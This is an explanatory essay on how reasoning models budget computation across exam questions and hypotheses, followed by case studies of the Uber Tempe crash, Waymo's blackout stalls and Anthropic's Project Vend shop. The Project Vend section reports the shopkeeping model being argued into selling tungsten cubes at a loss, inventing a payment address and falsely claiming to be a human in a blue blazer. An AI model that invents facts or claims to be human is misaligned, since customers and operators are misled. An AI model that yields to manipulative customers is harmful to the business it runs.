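*Thinking Hard, Not Smart* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, August 2026) tested seven reasoning models on exams of 5, 10 or 20 competition mathematics problems, with the points for each problem printed beside it. The model saw all the problems at once and had one token budget for the whole exam. The budget did not grow with the number of problems. The model could work in any order, skip problems and come back to them.

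A model taking such an exam should prioritize questions by points per token. A 12-point question that takes 6,000 tokens yields 2 points per thousand tokens, and a 5-point question that takes 1,000 tokens yields 5, so the 5-point question should come first. The model has to estimate whether it can solve each question and how many tokens that will take. This is a value-of-computation problem, in which tokens spent on one question can't be spent on the others.

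Fan and colleagues measured what the models' effort depended on, using rank correlations, which run from −1 to 1. These are averages over the seven models:

| | 5 questions | 10 questions | 20 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens spent and position in the exam | −0.17 | −0.38 | −0.48 |
| Tokens spent and difficulty | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Tokens spent and point value | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.11 |

The models used fewer tokens on later questions, and this pattern was stronger in longer exams. They mostly answered questions in the order given, with a correlation of about 0.68 between a question's position and when the models tackled it. That order is as good as any other if all questions carry the same points and nobody can judge their difficulty in advance. But the point values in the last row ranged from 1 to 15, and they had almost no effect on the models' behavior.

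The models used more tokens on harder questions, but less reliably as the exam got longer. Fan and colleagues infer that the models kept working on a hard question once they were in the middle of it, for as long as the budget allowed, rather than planning to use more tokens on it.

Fan and colleagues counted a question as attempted if the model spent at least 200 tokens on it or worked on it in two separate stretches. The five smaller models attempted 80% of the questions in the shortest exams and 40% in the longest. DeepSeek-V4 Flash attempted 4.5 questions out of 10 on average, and only 4.7 out of 20. Some of this drop is unavoidable when the budget stays the same, so it matters more which questions the models chose. To assess those choices, the researchers gave each model every question separately, with up to 40,960 tokens, and used the results to estimate points per token. In one set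 of 10-question exams, the attempted questions overlapped with the best choices by 59%, the same as random selection would give, and with the earliest questions by 76%. About a third of the tokens went to questions that the same model got wrong even when it could spend up to 40,960 tokens on that question alone.

Fan and colleagues compared the shared budget with a cruder policy that gave each question an equal share of the budget in a separate prompt. On the 20-question exams, all seven models scored higher with equal shares, by an average of 5 percentage points. On the 5-question exams, the shared budget did better by 2.6 points. Separate prompts also stop the questions from interfering with one another, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of allocation.

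### What a planning prompt changed

Fan and colleagues then added a prompt saying that questions might differ in difficulty and that the model should plan its token use wisely. On the 20-question exams, this raised the share of questions the five smaller models attempted from 40% to 54%, but the correlation between effort and point value fell from 0.16 to 0.08. The models spread their tokens more evenly without directing them to the questions worth the most points. A hint that they could skip questions had at most about half the planning prompt's effect on coverage, and a hint to recheck answers did not help.

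One test put the hardest questions first and gave them the fewest points. DeepSeek-V4 Flash and Pro, the strongest models in the study, scored 16 to 19 percentage points lower than when the same questions ran from easy to hard. They lost points because they mostly worked through the questions in the order given, though they could have started with the easier ones at the end. The smaller Qwen3 models scored about the same in both orders, and Qwen3-32B tended to work on later questions first.

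The prompt may have encouraged this pattern, because it ended with the instruction to "Think through each question carefully". The model also had to keep track of how much reasoning it had used, since it wrote its reasoning as one continuous text. Still, the pattern reappeared when the task was to predict what short Python functions would return, and there the models followed the order of the questions almost exactly, with a correlation of 0.99.

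The exam doesn't show whether a model planned badly or failed to follow a good plan. *TRIAGE* (Nazi and Dipta, 2026) tests planning separately by making the model commit to which problems it will attempt, in what order and with how many tokens, before it starts on any of them.

### When to pay for a richer set of hypotheses

A learner whose predictions keep failing faces a harder choice than someone taking an exam, who can at least see the questions. The learner must decide whether its current hypotheses are good enough or whether to spend computation on a wider set. In *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?* (preprint, 10 November 2026), Li, Chen and colleagues built a game around this choice that is small enough to solve almost exactly.

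The game has 16 positions in a row, and each has the label 0 or 1. The learner sees labels one at a time and must give a probability for each before it appears. Its default predictor assumes a single boundary, with 0 below it and 1 from there up. When a label contradicts the default predictor, there are four possible sources of the failure:

- *Noise*: the boundary is right, but the game misreports 8% of all labels at random.
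- *Exception*: one or two positions really do have the opposite label.
- *Drift*: the boundary has moved, which the default predictor can handle.
- *Missing structure*: the 1s form a block with an upper end as well as a lower one, which the default predictor cannot represent.

The learner can carry on as before, *patch* one position by predicting it from its own record, *expand* by switching to a predictor that considers all four sources, or wait to see the next label before choosing. Each prediction scores the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the label that appeared, so a probability of 0.9 scores −0.11 and 0.5 scores −0.69. The learner's total is the sum of these scores, minus a small deduction for each patch or wait and a larger one for expanding.

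Li and colleagues give a simple formula for whether expanding now is better than never expanding. Let p be the probability that the richer predictor is needed, H the number of rounds left and c the price. Let Δ be the loss per round from not expanding when the learner should, and δ the loss per round from expanding when it needn't. Expanding is worth

H × [pΔ − (1 − p)δ] − c

Suppose Δ is 0.5, δ is 0.05 and c is 4. The learner should expand if p is above 0.33 with 30 rounds left, or above 0.82 with 10 rounds left. A learner that is 60% sure the default predictor is inadequate should therefore expand with 30 rounds left but not with 10, even if its evidence is the same.

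### One history with three right answers

In the main example, 16 observations fit a boundary at position 4, except that position 15 has twice shown a 0 where the boundary predicts a 1. The learner has never seen position 16, which should also show 0 if there is a block of 1s ending at position 14, but should show 1 if position 15 is just an exception. An ideal learner that knows how the game works gives the block a probability of 0.71 and the exception a probability of 0.21.

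Suppose expansion carries a penalty of 4 and 30 rounds remain. If position 16 comes next, the learner should wait, because that label will help it decide. Waiting is worth 0.33 more than the best immediate choice. Every explanation predicts the same label at position 2, so if that position comes next, waiting gains nothing and the learner should expand at once. With position 16 next, the learner should instead expand immediately if the penalty is 0.5, and only patch position 15 if the penalty is 16.

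A patch repairs one position, whereas the block rule also predicts positions the learner has never seen. Expanding is better than patching when

n × g × H > price of expanding − price of patching

where n is the number of positions that the rule covers and the patches don't, and g is the expected loss per round from each of them. The evidence can favour the block well before this condition holds. When the next label is uninformative, a learner with two odd positions should expand only if the difference in price, divided by the rounds left, is at most 0.20. With five odd positions, the limit is 0.56. If expansion costs 4 and a patch costs 0.5, the difference per round is 0.12 with 30 rounds left and 0.35 with 10. With 10 rounds left, then, five odd positions justify expanding and two don't.

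### Models that noticed the failures and did nothing

Li and colleagues first trained small Transformer networks only on this game. The networks that learned from their scores alone, without seeing a correct action, came close to the ideal boundary for expanding. Across training methods, the small networks lost 0.04 to 0.09 per game compared with the reference policy, while a rule that expands whenever the evidence crosses one fixed threshold lost 1.19. The networks trained on scores alone were worse at patching. They patched without expanding in 9% of the games with exceptions, whereas the reference policy did so in 41%.

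General language models did much worse. Li and colleagues described the game in words to 13 models from the OLMo 3, Llama 3.1 and Tülu 3 families, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters. When the prompt gave only the observations, the prices and the rounds left, the models made essentially the same decision whatever had happened in the game. For the OLMo 3 Instruct models, the probability of expanding differed by at most one percentage point between the four sources of failure.

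Li and colleagues also gave the same models a version of the prompt that differed only in its ending, which asked which label the model expected at positions it hadn't seen. In 53% to 65% of the situations where the reference policy would expand, the answers had moved towards what the block rule predicts. But in those situations, "expand" was never the most likely action for ten of the 13 models, and the other three models' actions didn't follow their predictions.

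The models' predictions also shifted at positions well inside the block, where the right rule gives no reason for a change. A learner that explained the odd labels by moving the boundary would make the same shifts. The models detected that the labels were odd but seem to have explained them with hypotheses they already had, so these results don't support the claim that they knew the right rule and failed to apply it.

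Li and colleagues gave the models a summary of where the default predictor kept failing, similar to the tables that helped the seaweed farmers, but it made almost no difference. They then described all four sources and their probabilities, to rule out the possibility that the models simply didn't know about blocks. In games with only noise, this raised Qwen 3 8B's probability of expanding from under 2% to 71%. But the increase was about as large without a block as with one. Knowing about blocks did not enable the model to tell when they mattered, at least with its reasoning switched off.

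Finally, the models were told how much expanding would gain per round. A gain of 0.21 per round adds up to 6.3 over 30 rounds, which justifies a price of 4, but to only 2.1 over 10 rounds, which doesn't. Without reasoning, 11 of the 13 models expanded more often when the stated gain was larger but took little or no account of the price or the rounds left. The other two expanded almost every time. Three models were then allowed to reason before choosing, and all three weighed the gain against the price and the rounds left in roughly the right proportions. Qwen 3 8B needed about 1,000 tokens of reasoning to do so.

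Reasoning helped much less when only the history was available. Qwen 3 8B typically wrote about 14,000 tokens, then expanded only 3 to 6 percentage points more often in games with a block than in matched games without one. Li and colleagues had decided beforehand to require a gap of at least 10 points before concluding that the model was using the evidence. The model kept considering a single boundary, and the words "interval" and "block" appeared in fewer than 1% of its attempts. This result comes from one model because the other two ran out of tokens before they finished. But it suggests that the hard part is estimating the gain from a richer set of hypotheses, and that comparing this gain with the price is fairly easy.

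### People who stop and models that carry on

The exam models kept working on early questions at the expense of later ones. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Wang, 2026) reanalysed public data from people and six open-weight reasoning models to study persistence on single problems. The main task was 400 visual puzzles in which the solver studies pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that connects them, and applies it to a new grid.

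Puzzles that took people longer also tended to produce longer reasoning from the models, though the correlations were only 0.16 to 0.30. Wang found that, on the same puzzle, people's successful attempts lasted about 27% longer than their failed ones, whereas the models' failed attempts were about 26% longer than their successful ones. Even compared with successful attempts of the same length, the models' failed attempts contained more hesitation words, such as "wait" and "hmm".

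People did not always give up early. Among failed human attempts, the quickest quarter had a median of 16 grid edits, and the slowest quarter had 79. Wang suggests that people stop when another step no longer seems likely to help, whereas the models may keep treating further work as promising.

I would be cautious about calling the models' persistence a mistake, because

 a person who abandons a puzzle saves time and effort, and a model in these tests saved nothing by stopping. If tokens have no price, it makes sense to continue while there is any chance of success. Wang proposes a better test, which is to assign token budgets at random and see whether accuracy still rises as the budget grows.

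The data are also limited because each model tried each puzzle only once. They allow comparisons between different models on the same puzzle, but can't show when any one model chooses to stop. A task about physical and social intuition gave results in the same direction. On a task about logical relations, Wang analysed people and models separately and found that successful attempts were longer than failed ones in both groups, but each model made only five to eight errors.

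### Training a model to skip

In *ROI-Reasoning*, Zhao, Tian and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to decide how much reasoning to give a problem before starting on it. The model first learns from examples either to skip a problem or to predict whether its solution will take under 256 tokens, 256 to 512, or more. It then practises on sets of three problems with a shared token budget, and earns a reward for a problem only if both its answer and its predicted length range are correct.

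On papers that put harder problems first and allowed only 512 tokens, training raised the model's average score from 0.15 to 0.93 out of 3. DeepSeek-V3.2, which has 685 billion parameters and had no such training, scored 0.49. With 1,024 tokens, the trained model's advantage over larger models was less consistent, and GPT-4o-mini outscored it. The gains carried over to papers with four or five problems and to budgets of up to 4,096 tokens.

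Only part of this improvement is better allocation. Even when the easiest problems came first, the trained model scored 1.08 with 512 tokens and the original scored 0.55, so the trained model had probably also learned to write shorter solutions. The problems came from three collections of very different difficulty, and a model could gain a lot just by recognising the hardest kind and skipping it. The order of the problems was fixed. In the main tests every answer was worth one point, so those scores don't show whether the model would take point values into account.

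### Handing control to another model

Wen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *MetaCtrl*, left the reasoning model unchanged and trained a second model, a controller with 4 billion parameters, to supervise it. At paragraph breaks, the controller reads the reasoning so far and either lets the model continue or tells it to be brief, skip unnecessary steps, or finish. During training, the controller earns a reward for each correct answer, and the reward is larger if the reasoning was shorter.

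Across seven benchmarks, this raised the average accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter reasoner by 4.7 percentage points and cut its output by 53%. The same controller raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy by 2.9 points and cut its output by 50%, without having been trained on that model. On a 32-billion-parameter reasoner, it saved nearly as many tokens but left accuracy almost unchanged. These tests cover only how long to work on one problem, not how to divide a budget among several.

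Larger general models were worse controllers than the small trained one. On a 2024 mathematics competition, the 7-billion-parameter reasoner scored 50% by itself, 57% with the trained controller and 30% with GPT-5.6 Luna as the controller. The general models often cut reasoning short on difficult problems. The small controller had a similar fault before training, when it chose brevity in 87% of its decisions on the hardest problems in one benchmark. Training reduced this to 8%.

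*Thinking Before Thinking* (Dahal, Bakhtin et al., 2026) applies the idea to long tasks with GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, without training any of them. Its controller reviews what the work has established, proposes next steps, judges which is worth its share of the remaining budget, and sends instructions to "workers", which are further calls to the same model. The paper compares this controller with a simpler agent that uses the same workers but chooses each step in a single call.

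At the largest budgets, the more deliberate controller scored higher in all 12 comparisons, with average gains of 3.6 to 4.2 points depending on the benchmark. On a test of rebuilding software from its documentation and a working copy, GPT-5.5 scored 71.5% with this controller and 63.7% with the simpler agent. The simpler agent stopped after using about 18% of its 1,200 calls, so part of the gain may come from working longer. It probably stopped too soon, unlike Wang's models, which continued despite failure.

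With Opus 4.8, the simpler agent roughly doubled its calls as its budget grew but gained only 2.6 points. With a budget of only 400 calls, the deliberate controller scored 56.6%, below the simpler agent's 62.7%, because planning used up calls that could have gone to the work itself. In a set of chess problems, extra checking sometimes seemed to overturn correct answers. Dahal and colleagues gave both systems the same call limit but didn't match the length or price of the calls, and they didn't test the controller's parts separately.

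### Decision theory's assumptions or the models' training?

The exam meets most of decision theory's requirements, since it lists every question, gives each one's point value and fixes the budget. It violates the assumption that computation uses no resources, because estimating a question's difficulty takes tokens. But that violation can't explain why a model would ignore a point value printed next to the question, since reading it takes almost no computation.

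Training is a more likely cause. Training a model mainly on separate problems, each with its own budget, does little to teach it that tokens spent on one problem are unavailable for another. The small Transformers, the 1.5-billion-parameter model and the trained controller all show that training can change how a system allocates effort. This evidence is indirect, because nobody in these studies trained a model on problems that share a budget and then tested it on Fan and colleagues' exam.

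The assumption that computation is free matters more for the controller that lost six points by planning on a small budget, because estimating how much computation a calculation will take also uses computation. Better training might reduce this overhead but can't remove it.

An incomplete list of possibilities is harder to correct through training. Li and colleagues could tell the models what they would gain by expanding because they had enumerated all 7,352 configurations of their game. Nobody can list every situation a delivery robot might face in a new building. The small Transformers learned when to expand from thousands of games in which the missing structure was always a block and the option to expand was always available, with a penalty for using it. The robot has no option labelled "consider wet floors", and practice with blocks gives little reason to think it would invent one.

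None of these studies tested Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4, the strongest public models in December 2026. Dahal and colleagues used the models closest to these. Li and colleagues mostly used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, although they found the same inability to tell from the history when to expand in checks at 32 billion. Wang's models are older still. QwQ-32B, one of those models, solved 20 of the 400 grid puzzles (5%), whereas Gemini 3.1 Pro with Dahal and colleagues' controller solved 84% of a harder successor to that test.

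Models that are better at solving problems do not necessarily allocate their reasoning better. On the 20-question exams, the two DeepSeek-V4 models attempted a smaller share of the questions than any of the weaker models. Giving the same exams to a current frontier model would be an inexpensive way to check whether this pattern still holds.

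## Investigations of driverless cars and of a shop run by a language model

Researchers choose what an AI system will face in an experiment, but nobody does on a public road or in a working shop, so investigators have to reconstruct a failure there from whatever records exist. The records are unusually detailed for a fatal crash in Arizona, fairly good for a night when driverless taxis stalled in San Francisco, and less detailed for a small office shop run by a language model. The shop's customers were also trying to outwit the model, a problem the cars mostly didn't have.

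### Tempe, 5.6 seconds

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo, had been driving itself for 19 minutes. An Uber employee sat in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

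The car's sensors were radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. They first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet away. The system tracked her until the crash but failed to correctly predict her path.

The software put each object into a class: vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other". It then predicted the object's path from the typical goal of that class and from the object's earlier positions. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, would usually get the goal of continuing along the lane. Several details of this design mattered in Tempe:

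- When the software changed an object's class, it stopped using the positions it had recorded under the old class. One position says nothing about speed or direction.
- Objects classed as "other" had no goal, because the software did not know what they were. It treated them as standing still and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path.
- Pedestrians away from a crosswalk had no goal either. The software could still predict that they would cross, but only from their movement, and only if it went on classifying them as pedestrians.

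The software never classified the woman as a pedestrian. The car's log shows what it did instead:

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other | standing still |
| 4.2 | vehicle | standing still |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | vehicle and other, alternating | along the left lane and standing still, alternating |
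| 2.6 | bicycle | standing still |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the left lane |
| 1.5 | other | standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's path |

At 3.9 seconds the software had classified her the same way for long enough to use her earlier positions. But it combined them with a vehicle's typical goal, so it predicted that she would move along the left lane with the traffic, when she was walking across it. At 1.5 seconds it planned to steer to the right of her, taking her to be a stationary object. She kept walking, and 0.3 seconds later there was no room to steer around her.

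Predicting her path did not require identifying what she was. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that an object is 0, 0.7 and 1.4 metres from the kerb at half-second intervals. The obvious guess for its next position is 2.1 metres, whether it is a pedestrian, a bicycle or a shopping trolley. Uber's software discarded the evidence about movement each time it changed the object's class. A robot that updated its beliefs as a partially observable Markov decision process prescribes would have kept that evidence while moving probability from one class to another.

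### One second without braking

Uber had also restricted how the car could brake. Its software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, about 70% of the acceleration due to gravity, or increasing the braking faster than a set limit. In an emergency, the software suppressed braking for one second while it checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path. The operator could also take over during that second. Uber wanted to avoid hard braking for false alarms, which are common in a system under development.

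The software did not alert the operator when the one-second delay began. If the danger remained after the delay, the software braked as hard as Uber's limits allowed, but only if that would still prevent a collision. If it would not, the software sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently.

In Tempe, the suppression began 1.2 seconds before impact, when the car was going 43 mph. The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator turned the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

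The lost second may have contributed less to her death than it seems. By a rough calculation from the recorded speeds, the car was just over 20 metres from her when the suppression began. Braking at 7 metres per second squared from that moment would have cut the impact speed to roughly 20 mph, but with Uber's limit on how quickly braking could build up, the car would still have hit her at more than 30 mph. A correct prediction two seconds earlier would have helped far more than a faster reaction at the end.

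### The operator and the company

The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. Throughout the trip, she was distracted by her phone and her account was streaming a television show. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put the phone. She looked down about 6 seconds before impact and up again about 1 second before.

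An attentive operator would probably have prevented the crash or made it less severe. Nothing blocked the view, and in a test four nights later, a police officer driving the same car could see a stand-in pedestrian from 637 feet away. The investigators estimated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the woman and start to react.

The investigators also listed contributing causes, including the woman's decision to cross there, possibly while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. They mostly criticized Uber, which had not assessed the risks properly, had supervised its operators poorly and had done too little about *automation complacency*, the tendency to stop watching a system that rarely fails. Research consistently finds that people are very bad at monitoring automation and get worse at it as the automation improves.

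About five months before the crash, Uber reduced the number of employees in each car from two to one. A camera filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. Uber also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two radar systems could interfere with each other and the brakes could not prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. The braking system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly.

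Uber's design relied on the operator's attention but did nothing to direct it. The software never had to determine whether to alert her, because Uber assumed she was already watching.

### What Uber knew and its software did not

Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. Operators told investigators that they routinely met people crossing away from crosswalks, and Uber used motorised dummies to train them for it. The software, however, could not assign pedestrians the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk. It did have a class for pedestrians and could sometimes have predicted a crossing, so this was not quite unawareness in the strict sense.

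The sensors supplied more than five seconds of data about the woman, but the software discarded her earlier positions each time it changed her classification. It would have discarded any additional position at the next change too. A designer who checked only whether the car was observing the right things would have missed this fault.

After the crash, Uber changed the software so that it could treat a pedestrian anywhere as intending to cross, and so that it kept an object's earlier positions when the object's class changed. Uber ended the one-second suppression, let the car brake even when braking could only make a collision less severe, and quadrupled the limit on how quickly braking could build up. It left the Volvo's emergency braking on. It also went back to two employees per car and installed a camera system that sounds a chime when the employee in the driver's seat looks away for several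 seconds.

When Uber simulated the crash with newer software, the car identified the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. Uber ran this test itself, on the accident that prompted the repairs, so it gives little evidence about other accidents. Some repairs also apply more widely than others. Adding the goal of crossing anywhere helps with jaywalkers, while keeping an object's earlier positions should help with anything that moves, including kinds of objects nobody has listed.

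### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, a driverless taxi company owned by Alphabet, had planned for dark signals. Its cars treat them as four-way stops and crossed more than 7,000 that day, according to the company's blog post *Autonomously navigating the real world*. But a car sometimes requests confirmation from a remote employee and waits for an answer before proceeding.

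According to the timeline in Waymo's filing to its state regulator (Waymo, 2026), the first signals failed around noon, and the company reports no notable trouble with them for several hours. At about 5 pm, requests rose well above normal and replies slowed. Some cars waited at dark intersections, which added to the congestion. The company suspended its service at about 5:55 pm.

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. After over 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. In its summary of a later hearing, the San Francisco County Transportation Authority reports that people had to retrieve at least 63 cars. It also reports that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, which can't be right, because that is nearly twice as many as were in the area. That figure counts stops, some of which were ordinary traffic delays,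 and one car could account for several.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) gives the city's account. One stalled car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another blocked a fire engine on its way to a burning building. At the substation, where the first crew arrived at 2:20 pm, firefighters had to spend time moving a Waymo car out of the way. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent a total of 2 hours and 36 minutes on the calls, mostly on hold. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) reports that the mayor texted Waymo's chief executive about a car in front of a fire engine.

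### Why a team that is large enough on ordinary days fails

Waymo has not published the figures needed to reconstruct its backlog, so this example uses invented numbers. Suppose a company has 600 cars. Each sends an average of one request an hour, independently of the others, and a reviewer takes about a minute to answer. That is 10 requests a minute, enough to keep 10 reviewers busy. The company employs 20 to handle busy periods. By a standard queueing formula, only about 0.4% of requests have to wait, and those wait about six seconds on average.

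When the power fails, each car stops at a dark signal and sends a request. Five minutes after getting an answer, it reaches another dark signal and sends a new request. The 20 reviewers can still answer only 20 requests a minute, so each of the 600 cars gets an answer once every 30 minutes. It spends 5 of those minutes driving, 24 waiting for a reviewer and 1 being dealt with. At any moment, 480 cars are stopped in the road waiting for a reviewer.

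The same company would have done better when it was smaller. With 60 cars, it would have needed 5 reviewers to keep the share of delayed requests at 0.4%:

| | 60 cars, 5 reviewers | 600 cars, 20 reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Cars per reviewer | 12 | 30 |
| Requests delayed on an ordinary day | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Cars waiting during the blackout | 30 (50%) | 480 (80%) |
| Wait for each answer | 6 minutes | 24 minutes |

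When requests are independent, busy and quiet moments largely cancel out across a big fleet, so the company can safely assign more cars to each reviewer as it grows. During the blackout they don't, because all the cars have the same reason to ask. Answering every request without a queue would take at least 100 reviewers. The company couldn't learn this from ordinary days, because its record of prompt answers would look equally good at both sizes.

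Waymo's explanation fits this pattern. The company says it set up its confirmation checks during its early deployment, that they worked in smaller outages, and that it is now adapting them to its current scale. Waymo has about 70 remote employees on duty at any time for the whole fleet, according to CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall*. The fleet has more than 2,500 cars, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), so there would be about 36 cars per employee if all the cars were on the road.

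The example also shows that the usual way of deciding when to ask a person for help is incomplete. It weighs one interruption against one delay, but a request in a queue also delays everyone behind it. When the wait is 24 minutes, a car that is fairly sure it can treat the signal as a four-way stop should probably proceed without asking. The cars' questions also had nearly the same answer. One person who established that the power was out across a district could have answered hundreds of them at once, but the system handled each car separately.

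Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, notes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some of the stalled taxis were blocking other Waymo taxis, so clearing a jam could depend on which car got help first. Getting the order right is hard if the software and the remote staff treat every car as independent.

### Did the cars lose their connection?

A rival explanation is that the cars couldn't reach anyone. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the outage had knocked out cellular networks as well as traffic lights. CBS News later said the cars lost contact with their base when 5G coverage failed. It quoted Billy Riggs, an engineering professor, who argued that the cars could have pulled over without a connection and that regulators had created the problem by requiring one.

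Before Waymo gave its account, Smith had suggested that the cars might have lost communications or rejected the advice they received, or that the company might have managed its queue of requests badly.

The evidence favors too many requests over lost connections as the explanation. Waymo reports that far more requests arrived than usual, and a request that never arrives can't add to a backlog. The dispatchers' calls also reached the hotline and were then left on hold, which suggests a shortage of staff. But the account of the backlog comes from Waymo, which has the most at stake, and its filing does not address coverage. Some cars may well have lost their connection in some streets while others waited in the queue. Logs showing when each car sent its request and when it got a reply would settle the question, but Waymo has not released them.

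Hiring more reviewers would not help a car with no signal. Letting the car proceed without confirmation helps in both cases, but only if it has permission before the connection fails.

### Repairs for the last emergency

Waymo now has an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic lights, and the company can mark a region as blacked out. Chinmay Jain, its director of product management, told San Francisco's supervisors that cars in such a region no longer need to contact remote staff at dark lights (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). One human judgement replaces hundreds of separate questions, which is the right fix for the problem in the example.

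The instruction about traffic lights also addresses only blackouts. An earthquake could produce many requests at once about rubble, smoke and people in the road, and the instruction wouldn't help with those. Philip Koopman, an expert on automated vehicle safety, told Reuters that a company that handles a blackout badly should have to prove that it can handle an earthquake. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wanted federal rules requiring backup for remote operations. An alert for any sudden rise in requests, whatever their subject, would cover more of these cases. Waymo also told the supervisors that it had created a way to prioritise urgent problems, which could help in any emergency.

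The next shared event was the 4 July holiday in 2026, when Waymo cars got stuck in gridlock around San Francisco's celebrations and some ran out of battery (Clark, 2026, *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars*). Two weeks later, the mayor asked for statewide standards for driverless cars during emergencies and major events, according to *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026). In August, a bill that would set standards for remote operators in emergencies was awaiting a vote in the State Assembly, and *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities* (Conklin, 2026) argued for it on behalf of California's cities.

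In November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles ordered Waymo to stop driving on freeways, citing an "imminent hazard". The company linked the order to recent encounters with construction zones on Highway 101, according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026). The gridlock and the construction zones were different situations that each needed their own response. Neither tested the blackout repair, which may work exactly as intended.

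### A shop whose customers could argue

Most people who get in a driverless car's way aren't trying to exploit it, but the customers of a shop run by a language model had good reason to try. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes an experiment that year in which Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop consisted of a refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for self-checkout. The model, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and had to avoid going bankrupt. It could search the web, keep notes and talk to customers over Slack, the office messaging system.

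Andon Labs had already built a simulated version. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tested whether a model could stay coherent over a long series of simple tasks, such as ordering drinks and setting prices. Performance often deteriorated as the simulation went on. A formula calculated sales from factors such as the price and the weather, so the simulated customers could buy less if a drink was too expensive but couldn't ask for a discount.

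Anthropic's employees talked Claudius, the language model running the shop, into selling them tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. According to IntuitionLabs, one ruse involving a "legal influencer" led it to give away cubes and offer discounts. Claudius also gave all its customers steep discounts and invented a payment address, according to The Executive Brief's *Anthropic's vending machine became an AI café in just 12 months*. At one point it claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer. The shop lost money over the month.

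A simulation could have revealed some of this. The agent invented a payment address and a blazer without help from customers, and a long simulated run might produce something similar. But the tungsten losses required people who wanted something, tried one argument after another and noticed which ones worked. A price that is too low costs the agent money on the items it sells in *Vending-Bench*, but in the office customers also learned from it that asking was worthwhile. These customers were friendly, but they were still opponents who changed their approach as they learned, and the formula could not adjust to them.

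Claudius was trained on an enormous amount of human writing, including writing about haggling, flattery and fraud, so it would be a stretch to call this unawareness. In *Project Vend*, Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, quotes part of its instructions. That part covers profits, wholesalers, bankruptcy and order sizes, but doesn't mention customers who might be trying to trick the owner. Claudius had the concept of such customers but apparently didn't apply it when an employee asked for a favour.

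### Newer models and a manager

For the second phase, Anthropic and Andon Labs used newer models and changed how the shop worked. AllMind's *Project Vend*, a summary of Anthropic's report, lists Claude Sonnet 4.0 and 4.5, web search, a system for keeping customer records and a better view of the inventory. It also lists two more agents, one to make merchandise and one, named Seymour Cash, to act as chief executive. Seymour Cash set business goals and approved strategies. The shop expanded to three locations.

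It also began to make money, and according to The Decoder, weeks of selling goods at a loss largely stopped. This improvement came within a year, in a shop with real customers, and it counts against any claim that language models can't run a small business.

The results don't show which change caused the improvement, because the models, the tools and the management all changed. Better records are a plausible cause, since a shopkeeper that can easily look up what an item cost is less likely to agree to sell it for less. The chief executive's contribution is harder to judge, because Seymour Cash was also an AI agent, and a supervisor with the same weaknesses as the shopkeeper may approve the same bad deals. The Decoder reports that serious flaws remained, and that the agents spent some of their time debating "eternal transcendence". To separate these effects, Andon Labs would have to run the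 new model without the manager and the old model with it, ideally with customers who were equally determined to get free cubes.

A simulation can make such comparisons cheaply, and simulations have become more complex. *AutoVend* (2026) describes Andon Labs' Vending-Bench 2, which lasts a simulated year, and its Arena version, in which several agents compete, each with its own machine. Andon Labs also drew on its experience with real machines to add dishonest suppliers and customers who demand refunds, so later agents are tested on the trick that surprised the first shopkeeper. *AutoVend* also points out that an agent's final result reveals little about why it succeeded or failed, so some newer tests trace gains and losses to individual actions. The real shop's profits have the same limitation.

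### The drives that nobody wrote up

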